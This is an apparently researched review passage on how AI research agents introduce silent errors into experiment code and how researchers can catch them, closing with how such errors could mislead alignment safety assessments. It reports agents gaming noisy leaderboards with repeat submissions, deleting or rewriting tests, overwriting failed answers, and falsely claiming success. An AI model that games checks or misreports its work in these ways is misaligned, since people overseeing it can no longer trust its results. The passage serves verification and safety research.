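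In 34 records, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and moved on without fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its method did worse than the baseline when fitted to all the data, tried for a long time to improve it, and then reported the shortfall. That was honest, and a human scientist who ran out of ideas might do the same. In 21 records, the agent made the task smaller without permission, for example by running fewer experiments. More time might not have helped. Some agents ran much longer than others, but a given agent's longer runs were no cleaner than its shorter ones.

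### Competing for a noisy score

An agent that understands its task may still abandon it when a score is easier to improve. In one set of automated alignment projects, teams of four to six Claude agents submitted findings to a shared leaderboard, which scored them on a hidden test. In the first project, one agent decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions, hoping for a lucky result. The researcher in charge had thought that all the agents stayed focused and did valuable work.

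Resubmission works because the best of several noisy scores tends to exceed the true score. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical submissions averages about 1.5 points above the true score. In a second project, agents had to collect evidence for a blog post, and an AI judge scored the post. The agents soon concluded that the judge's scores were noisy too. They mostly resubmitted the same post, so it had barely changed after about 150 submissions.

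In the best of these projects, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, which made the score useless. They then designed harder tests and used them to improve their method, and a rerun went much the same way. Although this is a single project with one repeat, it suggests that the agents in the other projects could have done the research but that the leaderboard distracted them from it, which no test of code comprehension would have predicted.

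### Faults that only further checks exposed

In November 2026, a team led by researchers at alphaXiv, a platform for research papers, reported on 936 agents that had spent up to twelve weeks doing research for 35 human-run laboratories. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. They wrote 936 studies with code and data, mostly on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes what happened when an agent that edited their journal began to look at code. The usual reviewers were unavailable, so the editor read the code of three waiting submissions, and within 15 minutes it had found a serious gap between code and claim in each:

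- a program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key
- a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover
- a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant. The agent was evidently able to find the fault once the warning gave it a reason to check.

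Reviewers that saw only the text did worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of the 16 drafts that had it, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions discussed the limitation. Another editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. The main conclusion failed in 77 of 156 cases where the criticism was major and 24 of 120 where it was minor. Major criticisms were therefore worth following up, though about half made no difference to the main result.

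Maier concludes that the agents checked reliably when they ran the code. That fits the tests of MechEvalAgent, which agreed with experts much less often when it couldn't run anything. However, the editor found the three worst faults by reading code, and may not have run it. Running code can also miss faults. Agents in the study recomputed headline findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested, but a script that overwrites wrong answers with right ones would pass such a test, because the saved file would already contain the right answers.

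The agents were worse at interpreting results than at checking them. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated this as proof that no effect existed. Agents also plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, and presented them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

Checks work best when researchers already have something correct to compare the results with. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* summarises several examples from OpenAI's field report on eight scientific-software projects, mostly in biology. In one project, agents rewrote STAR, a program that finds where fragments of genetic material belong in a genome. The team ran the old and new programs on 10,000 yeast fragments and got identical results for more than 99.8% of them.

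Even comparing a rewritten program with the original can miss a bug. When agents rewrote bayesm, a statistics package, one of them made the program use the reciprocal of a control parameter. A setting of 4 would become 0.25, but a setting of 1 would stay at 1 and the mistake would go unnoticed. The calculation also had another bug that earlier comparisons had missed. The researchers found it by generating thousands of artificial datasets from known values and running the program on each. If a correct program produces nine estimates per dataset, the known value should fall below all nine in about a tenth of the datasets, between the lowest two in another tenth, and so on. In the faulty version, the known value fell near the bottom too often.

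Both faults look like the kind of misunderstanding this reference covers, and the output gave little sign of either. Philip Ewels, who led another of the projects, never let the models judge the accuracy of their own work and built a separate set of tests instead. The report relies on participants' recollections of completed projects, so failed or abandoned attempts may well be missing, and OpenAI acknowledges that the eight projects aren't representative. The report is good evidence that such faults occur in competent teams' projects, but it doesn't show how often.

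### Misunderstanding, shortcut or misreport

Misunderstandings, shortcuts and misreports need different remedies, so it helps to know which of them caused each fault. The agent's working notes sometimes show this. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that oversold their success. Some sessions came from a public collection and others from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It mentioned in its notes that it was removing a failing test, then told the user, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests. The agent plainly knew about the deleted test, so this was a shortcut followed by a misreport.

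Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of sessions (roughly 170). This is compatible with the much higher rate in the follow-up papers, because the 2% covers only severe cases and a research paper gives an agent many more opportunities for error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 14,577 numerical claims in 99 of the papers, an average of about 147 each. If each number independently had a 99% chance of being right, 77% of papers that long would still contain at least one error.

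The published evidence for most cases in this section is less detailed than a set of working notes would be. The table gives the most plausible interpretation of twelve cases.

| Case | Most plausible reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted parameter in bayesm | Misunderstanding | No sign that the agent knew, and nothing to gain |
| Rate-limit errors plotted as a finding | Misunderstanding | The agents took a technical failure for data |
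| Text summariser trained from scratch | Shortcut | The download of the pretrained weights had failed |
| Near-identical leaderboard entries | Shortcut | The agent had called the score noise |
| Deleted test reported as converted | Shortcut and misreport | The agent's notes mention the deletion |
| Success claimed on robot-control tasks that had all crashed | Misreport | None of the nine runs had finished |
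| Generator replaced by a string lookup | Undecided | The paper gives two different accounts |
| BERT tested on the wrong tasks | Undecided | The agent may have misread the task or picked easier ones |
| Four experiments that never started | Undecided | The omission may have been a slip or a way to save time |
| Verifier that looked up the answer key | Undecided | The agent may not have seen that this defeated the purpose |
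| Failed attempts overwritten with correct answers | Undecided | It may have been leftover test code or deliberate cheating |
| 400 rounds of training claimed, 320 run | Undecided | The agent may have copied the plan or hidden a cut |

(The robot-control case comes from Yu and colleagues. The agent based its claim on CartPole, a much simpler balancing task that did run.)

Six of the twelve faults are undecided, and the other six classifications are judgements about likelihood. For example, the summariser's agent may have known that it was changing the experiment, or it may not have realised that the experiment was about the pretrained weights. Researchers tend to publish their clearest examples, so the undecided share would probably be higher in an unselected set of faults.

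Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results by hand, from a sample that favoured results that were easy to trace. They found the right source for 158. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else. For example, a paper might present a standard deviation as an average error, or credit a baseline's score to the new method. The remaining six appeared nowhere in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that when the agents reported a wrong number, they had usually attached a real number to the wrong experiment and had seldom made one up.

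Of the 53 untraceable numbers, 47 matched an entry somewhere in the agents' files. The agents may have copied those 47 from the wrong place rather than invented them, but the count alone can't show this, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that almost any value will turn up somewhere. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported results, so that the values were certainly wrong, about 88% of the altered values still matched some entry. At that rate, chance alone might have produced about 47 matches even if the agents had invented all 53 numbers. The altered values were close to real results, though, so they may match more often than pure inventions would. One "misattributed" number, a multiplier of 1.57 in a quantum-computing paper, matched a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. It's hard to believe that the agent copied its result from there.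 The mislabelled standard deviation is much better evidence of a mix-up, because the two quantities are related.

A missing number does not prove fabrication either, because an agent can calculate a value while writing and never save it. For this reason, Alfaqeeh and colleagues classify none of the six missing numbers as fabricated.

A second AI can read long records quickly, but its verdicts add uncertainty. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released a tool for studying such records, *Transect* (2026), and warned that models' interpretations of them can be wrong or misleading. It advised reviewers to read the supporting passages themselves. Repeating the run with the obstacle removed is a more direct way to tell a shortcut from a misunderstanding. If the pretrained weights download properly and the agent then uses them, it understood what the experiment required. If it still trains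 from scratch, the failed download was probably not the reason. None of these studies reports doing this, although it would often take little more than another run.

### No answer key and no human comparison

Observed runs show behaviour that comprehension tests miss, because many of these faults arose when a download failed, a simulator crashed, the agent had an incentive to score well on a leaderboard, or it had to write up its work. The runs also show how one fault can lead to another, as when Claude Fable 5's incomplete launch script led to an incomplete checker.

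Observed research runs can't show how many faults everybody missed, but a study with planted defects can. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 frontier agents collections of code or documents to review, some with defects hidden in them. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open all the files, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. Roughly half of all the reviews were therefore incomplete without the user being told. Agents missed the planted defects almost twice as often in runs where they claimed more than they had done as in runs where they had opened every file.

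The lack of a human comparison is just as limiting. No human scientists attempted the 15 follow-up papers under the same rules, and nobody gave graduate students Yu and colleagues' constraint files, a laptop and 18 hours. Human researchers also run fewer repeats than they planned, copy numbers from the wrong table and leave out failed experiments. We can't tell from a count of 114 defective papers whether agents do these things more often than people, and a strict enough judge might fail most human papers too. When Bai and colleagues applied the same checklist to agent and human projects, the human-written repositories did only slightly better.

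The alphaXiv team compared agents with people by having two Gemini models rate 202 of the agents' studies against 202 similar human preprints. The agents' studies scored about two points higher out of ten for experimental rigour, and the human preprints scored slightly higher for novelty. But the Gemini models saw only the text. In the same project, all 21 text-only judges the team tested failed a basic check involving scrambled text, and none of the three faults the agent editor found would have been visible in a well-written paper. A fair comparison would have people and agents adapt the same code under the same limits, with reviewers who could run the resulting code and didn't know who had produced it.

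## How to check one adapted pipeline

Researchers mostly check AI-written code by running it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts from a 2025 survey, each describing one task that a researcher had given to an AI tool. In 53%, the researcher reported running the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person. Respondents may have left out some checks, since they were recalling a single episode. Their confidence in their own checking had no reliable connection with the checks they reported.

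The adapted probe script from the padding example produces a score of 66%, which doesn't look wrong. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) describes padding faults as recurring problems in working systems. One such fault is leaving out the attention mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which slots hold real tokens. Without the mask, the model reads the padding as text. The checks below can expose the fault in the probe script even if the researcher doesn't know that the correct score is 90%.

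### Asking for a prediction before the run

Before running the script, the researcher can ask the assistant a question with a definite answer. For example, if a prompt has eight tokens and the new tokenizer pads it on the right to 12, which slot does `activations[:, -1]` read, and what does that slot hold? The correct answer is the twelfth slot, which holds a padding token; the prompt's last real token is in the eighth. An assistant that answers "the last token of the prompt" has described what the original author wanted the line to read, but the line no longer reads that token.

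The assistant should commit to an answer before it can run anything. The researcher then prints the token in that slot and compares it with the assistant's answer to test whether the assistant understands the code. If the token is padding, the code is wrong, whatever the assistant predicted.

The mention of padding in the question gives away much of the answer. A less leading approach is to ask the assistant to list every line that selects a token and to name the token each line selects for two given prompts, one of eight tokens and one of 12. The assistant then has to work out that the tokenizer will pad the shorter prompt. It is best to ask in a separate session with a copy of the code, because the question may otherwise prompt the assistant to fix the line, and the researcher will never know whether it would have noticed the fault unaided.

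Predictions can also test a proposed repair. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the last slot whose attention mask is 1, a rule that works with padding on either side. For the eight-token prompt, the last real token is in slot 8 under right padding and slot 12 under left padding, and the rule finds it in both cases. The repair described earlier, which counts the real tokens, works only under right padding.

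### Running the pipeline on a known answer

Nobody can look up how strongly a model represents danger, but the researcher can build a second dataset whose answer is obvious. Suppose every sentence ends in either "red" or "blue", and the label is the colour. The activations at the last real token almost certainly reveal which word it is, so a correct script should score close to 100%. The faulty script gets the four full-length prompts in ten right and guesses on the other six:

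0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 40% + 30% = 70%

The 66% on the real data could mean that the model represents danger weakly. That explanation doesn't work for a score of 70% on the colours, so the researcher has to look for a fault in the code.

The control works only if its data trigger the fault. If all the colour sentences had the same length, there would be no padding and the faulty script would score 100%. The control sentences should therefore vary in length at least as much as the real data. Even then, the faulty script might score well above 70%, because the padding may contain some information about the colour word. Printing the selected tokens avoids this problem.

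By contrast, no script should score much above 50% on new examples with random labels, so a high score on this control suggests that the labels have leaked into the data. Haklay and colleagues shuffled their agent's evidence for a similar reason. The random-label control would miss the padding fault, because correct and faulty scripts both score about 50%.

If the assistant writes the controls, someone should check that they run the real pipeline. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) warns of "paper tests", which an agent writes using placeholder data or a mock version of the code, and which can pass even when the pipeline is broken. It also warns that models often change a test to make it pass, so the researcher should keep the controls where the assistant can't edit them.

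### Changing something that shouldn't affect the result

Metamorphic testing is used for code whose correct output is unknown. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) explains that it checks a relation between the outputs of related inputs. For the probe, the number of prompts in a batch shouldn't matter. But with one prompt per batch, there is no padding and the script's accuracy rises from 66% to 90%. The difference shows that something is wrong, even if the researcher doesn't know which number is right.

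An even more revealing relation is to pad every prompt to a few slots more than the longest one needs, so that no prompt fills its row. A correct script still scores 90%, while the faulty one drops to 50%. But changing the order of the prompts within a batch leaves the faulty script at 66%, so reordering misses the fault. The change has to disturb the assumption that the code gets wrong, so somebody has to suspect that assumption first.

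Comparing the results prompt by prompt is safer, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Small numerical differences are normal. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 small text classifiers and changed only the conditions in which they ran. Identical runs matched exactly, and at full numerical precision, changing the batch size changed no labels. At a common reduced precision, it could shift the predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points, although labels changed mainly where the classifier was nearly undecided. A researcher should therefore run this test at full precision, after repeating one identical run to see how much the results vary on their own.

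A metamorphic test can also expose a fault that nobody was looking for. In left-padded classifiers based on GPT-2, changing the amount of padding changed the label in about one comparison in five. GPT-2 adds a learned value to each token based on its position, and the code included the padding slots when it numbered positions. An eight-token prompt in a row of 12 therefore got positions 4 to 11 instead of 0 to 7, so the model received a different input. Numbering the real tokens from zero removed the effect. The labels from a left-padded Qwen3 model, which handles positions differently, did not change. The original probe script could have had this fault with some models, even though it read the right slot.

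Researchers have measured how many planted faults metamorphic tests catch in machine-learning code. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes an experiment on Weka, a collection of standard algorithms, in which the tests caught 39 of 43 faults. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) reports that they caught 71% on average, but only 8 of 16 in a deep network called ResNet. In *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019), they caught 29 of 44. Perhaps most usefully, they also found eight issues in the working application that nobody had planted, even though it had already gone through the usual training and validation.

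Checking only the score would have missed many such faults. In another experiment the survey covers, between 8% and 40% of the bugs planted in Weka caused no statistically significant change in its performance.

Property-based testing, a related method, generates many inputs and checks that every output obeys a rule. The evidence for it is less impressive. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), property tests for four modules caught only 3 of 366 planted faults that the existing hand-written tests had missed. They caught far more faults per test than the hand-written tests did, so they may still be a good choice for a research script that has no tests.

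The same paper warns of expected values that change along with the fault. For example, a test might check that the probe's input equals `activations[:, -1]`. If the padding switches sides, both the input and the expected value change, so the test still passes. A better test compares against a fixed value, for example by checking that the selected token for the first prompt is "knife". Using fixed expected values in one suite of 13 tests raised the number of faults it caught from 12 to 21.

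The checks that come with a repository offer little protection. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) made small changes to published projects, such as using a different random seed or number of cross-validation folds. The projects' own checks detected two of the 23 changes that altered the computation. Some of the misses are reasonable, since a sound result should hold up under a new seed. But 13 of the 15 checks that Shulepov classified in advance required only that the script finish, and a script with the padding fault still finishes.

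### Making the code stop when an assumption fails

Controls and metamorphic tests work only when somebody remembers to run them. A check inside the script runs every time. The line with the -1 assumes that every row ends in a real token, and two more lines can enforce this:

```python
if not (mask[:, -1] == 1).all():
    raise ValueError("At least one row ends in padding")
```

The script runs as before with the original tokenizer, but with the new one it stops at the first batch that contains a short prompt, before calculating any score. Fred Hutch's guide recommends this approach, called fail-fast programming, to remedy the silent fallbacks described earlier.

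A coding assistant may well do the opposite. Suppose it repairs the index but protects the repair against errors:

```python
try:
    position = last_real_token(mask)
except Exception:
    position = -1
```

If the new tokenizer supplies no mask, `last_real_token` fails, and the script falls back to -1 and reports 66% again. Without the fallback, an error message would have revealed the missing mask within seconds. Instead, the script produces a believable score, and a reviewer would see a correct repair followed by a sensible precaution.

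Some evidence suggests that AI-written code hides errors more often than human code. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) scanned 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people, and found 0.435 serious cases per AI file and 0.242 per human file. Parris also built the scanner, which can't distinguish intended fallbacks from unintended ones, so the comparison needs repeating with other tools.

Tests seldom reach these fallbacks. According to *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), tests missed 81% of the lines that agents had added inside Python error-handling blocks, compared with 63% of ordinary assignments.

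Agents also tend to carry on when the data is inadequate. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, took questions about spreadsheets and either removed the data needed to answer them or added values that contradicted it. A model got full credit for stopping and saying what was missing, and half credit for noticing the problem but answering anyway. The best of eight models, GPT-5.5, averaged 24%. An assistant that answers despite such problems can't be relied on to add the right checks unprompted.

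The Fred Hutch group therefore instructs its agent to write code that fails immediately when an expected condition isn't met, with an error message that states the condition. A constraint file could hold the same rule. The guide gives no figures on how often the agent follows the rule. It also recommends finding invariants (facts that must be true if the pipeline is working) in the data's documentation and having the code check them. The choice of invariant matters, because the faulty probe script would pass a check that ten prompts produce ten rows of activations but fail a check that every selected slot has a mask of 1.

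### Having someone write the analysis again

Writing a second program without looking at the first can expose a fault that nobody thought to test for. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues tried this in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, using 48 papers in economics and political science whose results other researchers had already reproduced. A model turned each paper into a description of its methods and a set of results tables with the numbers removed. Research agents then used the description, the blank tables and the original data to write new code to fill in the tables. They never saw the paper, its code or its results, because agents that could see the results in early trials often copied them.

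Depending on the agent, 78% to 91% of the reproduced coefficients had the same sign as the originals. Always guessing "positive" would have matched 68% of the signs. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold, placed more than 80% of its coefficients within the original 95% confidence intervals and 43% within 2% of the published value. These rates exclude coefficients that the agents failed to produce, about one in five. Counting those as misses would lower the best agent's sign agreement from 91% to about 74%.

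When two programs disagree, either could be wrong. Kohler and colleagues had another model trace the mismatches to their causes, and gaps in the papers caused more of them than the agents' errors did. Missing data and faulty descriptions explained most of the rest. In one example of a gap, a paper didn't say which number stood for Democrats in its data, so one agent assumed 100 and another correctly assumed 200.

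When two agents repeated their work on 20 papers, about half of the coefficients differed significantly between runs by the same agent, although most tables kept roughly the same overall grade. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but by itself it is weak evidence that the adapted script is faulty.

The description given to a second assistant has to state what the researcher wants to measure. For the probe, it might be "Train a classifier on the activations of the last real token in each sentence." The resulting script should score about 90%, and comparing the two scripts prompt by prompt would show that they differ only on the short prompts. But if the researcher takes the description from the adapted script and writes "use the final position", the second script may well have the same fault.

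It takes less work to write a slow version with plain loops that is easy to check by eye, and compare it with the fast one on a small part of the data. The Fred Hutch guide also recommends this. For the probe, this means processing five or six prompts of different lengths one at a time.

Two copies of one model are a poor choice for this check because, like two reviews by the same model, they may make the same mistake and agree on 66%. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems, then measured how much a majority vote among several programs improved on a single one. Voting among three programs by the same model achieved 27% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 24%. Groups that mixed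 models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made little difference.

Different programs written by coding agents can contain the same mistake. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment with 48 agent-written versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

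Many of the faulty versions contained the same geometric error. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. These versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The error appeared in different agents' programs and in all three programming languages, so translating a pipeline into another language is not a reliable safeguard.

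Second versions are still worth having. Voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. For a single pipeline, a second version written by a different model or a person is more likely than one written by the same model to disagree with the original where the original is wrong.

### Planting a fault for the assistant to find

An assistant that produces a correct script may still miss the next fault. To test this, the researcher can insert a similar error elsewhere in a copy of the pipeline. Suppose another function averages the activations over a whole prompt. It should average eight slots for the eight-token prompt, but the planted version averages all 12, so a third of the values come from padding. The researcher then gives the assistant a task that involves this function and checks whether the assistant reports the error.

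It matters a great deal whether the assistant knows there is something to find. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of changes to open-source projects. The first change in each pair introduced a defect and the second repaired it, typically about three months later. In one pair, the testing tool Pytest began to recognise Python environments by a standard marker file, but environments made with the package manager Conda lacked that file. Like the -1, the change relied on an assumption that held in some settings and failed in others.

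Eleven models attempted the first change in each pair without being told about the defect. On average, they completed the requested task in 60.7% of cases, but they also avoided the defect in only 14.8% of cases, or about a quarter of the tasks they completed. When the researchers described the defect to them, the success rate was 91.2%. An agent's ability to fix a defect is therefore little evidence that it will notice one. The 14.8% figure doesn't show that the models are worse than people, since a human developer had made all of these mistakes.

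General warnings help somewhat. Asking Claude Opus 5 to anticipate problems raised its rate by 11 points from 24.5%, the highest of any model. But such prompts often made agents worse at the original task. Popular sets of code-review instructions did not help.

The researcher should start with an ordinary task, then ask for a general review, and only then point to the function that contains the fault. An assistant that finds the fault only at the last step understands it but needs someone else to suspect it first. The researcher should also have the assistant review some copies without the fault, to see whether it raises false alarms.

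A perfect result on a few planted faults is weaker evidence than it seems. If an assistant misses a share *m* of such faults, its chance of finding all 20 is (1 - *m*)^20. With a miss rate of 5%, it would still find all 20 about 36% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

*m* = 1 - 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So after 20 successes out of 20, a miss rate of up to about 14% remains plausible.

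| Faults planted, all found | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the assistant misses one of the 20 planted faults, the bound rises to about 22%. Few researchers will plant 299 faults in one pipeline, so this check can reveal a careless assistant but can't show that an assistant is highly reliable.

The calculation also assumes that the faults are independent and typical of those that matter. Twenty variations on a wrong index may be closer to one test than to 20. The bound covers only faults like those planted, so 20 successes with indexing errors don't show how the assistant would handle leaked test data.

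### When checking the code is enough

Some of these checks test the assistant's comprehension, while others test only the code.

| Check | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the run | The assistant (the printout tests the code) | Lines that nobody asks about |
| Known-answer data | The code | Faults that the control data don't trigger |
| One prompt per batch | The code | Faults unrelated to batching, such as a wrong layer number |
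| Check on the mask | The code | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |
| Independent second version | The code and the description | Mistakes that both versions share |
| Planted fault | The assistant | Kinds of fault that nobody planted |

For a researcher who needs one result from one script, testing the code is usually enough. If the script passes the controls, gives the same answers at every batch size and agrees with an independent version, how well its author understood it matters little. The checks must be run on the final version, because an assistant may change the script after it passes. A person or a second model can run them, as long as the model can execute code. Being able to do so made a large difference to MechEvalAgent's verdicts.

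Comprehension matters when the assistant will go on to make changes that nobody checks as closely, because a clean result on one script is weak evidence that later scripts will be correct. It also matters when the method itself may no longer apply. In the earlier example, where the model lets every token draw on the whole sentence, a script that reads the last real token would still pass all the code checks in the table. Only someone who understood why the script reads that token, whether the assistant or the researcher, would think to ask whether another position would be better.

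## What these errors mean for automating alignment research

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, has to determine whether a new model is safe to release. That judgement draws on many studies, and AI developers hope that research agents will carry out a growing share of them. Unintentional errors in the agents' code could then lead people to trust an unsafe model.

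### How a coding error could reach a safety decision

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes how this could happen. It models AI development as a series of agents, each of which works with human researchers on aligning the next. This work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys that agent, which then helps to assess its successor. One wrong assessment could therefore undermine all the later ones.

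Bowkis and colleagues consider how such a programme could fail through honest research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody has noticed. Either a single study is wrong, or the assessment combines sound studies wrongly. They set aside the possibilities that a scheming agent sabotages the research or that nobody finds a way to align the next agent.

The padding fault shows how a single study could mislead a safety assessment. Suppose a researcher uses the probe to check whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. The faulty script reports 66% instead of 90%, so the researcher concludes that the model barely represents the difference. That result would be disappointing in most research, but in a safety assessment it is reassuring, because a model that can't recognise tests can't save its bad behaviour for ordinary use. Many silent bugs weaken the signal that a script measures.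 When that signal is a sign of danger, the bug makes the model look safer, so people have less reason to investigate.

Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to find such errors harder to spot in AI-written research than in human research. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the evaluation's purpose to the model under test. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to read. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, and future research may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

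These are mostly predictions. The paper cites tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples. That shows that agents misbehave, but Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The evidence described earlier is mixed. OpenAI's code reviewer seemed to find bugs in Codex's code harder to spot than bugs in human code, but agents' projects did almost as well as human ones in the audit by Bai and colleagues. (A reviewer who misses honest mistakes would probably also miss deliberate ones of the same kind.)

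Other sciences have survived many initially undetected errors because later work corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, researchers may first learn that an assessment was overoptimistic when a misaligned system is released, which Bowkis and colleagues argue could be catastrophic.

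### Five studies that share one module

Combining studies goes wrong when their errors are related. Suppose five studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that makes its conclusion worthless. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five studies are faulty is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001 = 0.001%

Now suppose the five studies use the same module to load the model and select activations, and the 10% is the chance that this module is faulty. All five then fail together 10% of the time, which is 10,000 times as often as if they failed independently.

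Most real cases lie in between, with some faults in shared code and others in each study's own code. Each study has a 10% chance of being faulty in every row of the table.

| Chance that the shared module is faulty | All five studies faulty | At least one study faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 39% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared fault makes it about a thousand times as likely that all five studies fail together as it would be if their errors were independent. Sharing code does lower the chance that at least one study is wrong. But when errors are independent, the four sound studies will usually contradict the faulty one and prompt somebody to look, whereas five studies that are wrong in the same way agree with each other and give nobody a reason to check.

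The effect on a safety assessment can be large. Suppose that before the studies there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. A sound study always detects scheming, a faulty one always reports that the model is safe, and all five report that it is safe. If the faults are independent, the remaining chance of scheming is about 1 in 400,000. If all five depend on the shared module, it is:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

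That is about 1 in 41, the same as a single study would have given, because the other four added nothing. An assessor who counted five separate papers would still feel much safer. Real studies are less clear-cut, but the example shows why the number of studies can be misleading.

A shared module is fairly easy to find because each script lists it in the import statements at the top. Other links between studies are harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, so all ten fail if it is wrong. Separate programs can also contain the same mistake, as many of the 48 missile-interceptor programs did. Checking studies two at a time won't always reveal the problem. Suppose three studies are each wrong half the time, the first two independently, and the third is wrong whenever the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of them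 look unrelated, yet all three are wrong 25% of the time, instead of the 12.5% expected if all three were independent.

An assessor could avoid much of this by relying on a few important papers, but if an agent selects them, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues also point to safety engineering methods that map which pieces of evidence depend on each other. Such a map would be easy to make, at least for shared code.

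### Whether experiment code is easy to verify

How much of this risk comes from code depends on how well people can check it. Bowkis and colleagues use the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks have results that are easy to verify, such as a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies, lack clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, which almost anyone can do. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They count writing code for an experiment as crisp.

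Experiment code seems harder to check than a solution to a programming contest, which a program can run against known answers. With experiment code, usually nobody has the answers, and the written specification leaves out much of what the code must do, such as how to score refusals in a quiz or which token a probe should read. Researchers often discover these requirements only while writing the code, when they meet unbalanced data or an unstable calculation. Mathematicians can state a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but there is no comparable way to state that a script measures whether a model is lying.

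If checking code against its specification takes judgement, somebody who understands both has to do it. The assistant's documentation makes the code easier to review, but it isn't independent evidence that the code matches the specification, since one misreading can affect both the code and its description.

Rerunning experiments and fixing whatever looks wrong may not correct these errors, because this removes only the errors that show up in the results. In weak-to-strong training, for example, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, and researchers measure the share of the performance gap that the method recovers. In a hypothetical case where the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with perfect labels, a method that reaches 72% recovers 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap.

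Now suppose a scoring bug counts unreadable replies as correct. A second method answers only 66% of the questions correctly, but another 10% of its replies are unreadable, so the script reports 76% accuracy and a recovery of 80%, when the true recovery is 30%. Agents would build on the second method and drop the better one. Tests of whether data flows through the pipeline would still pass. Researchers usually investigate when a promising idea gets a disappointing result, but they have less reason to investigate a success or a failure they expected.

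The argument for reading code is strongest when the fault concerns what the code should measure, and weaker when a known-answer test or a change of batch size would expose the fault. Experts can also review code competently, so verifying it is a fuzzy task that people can supervise given enough time. Bowkis and colleagues themselves note that seemingly crisp tasks contain many judgement calls, so the disagreement is mostly about how much those details matter.

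### The case for relying on automated checks

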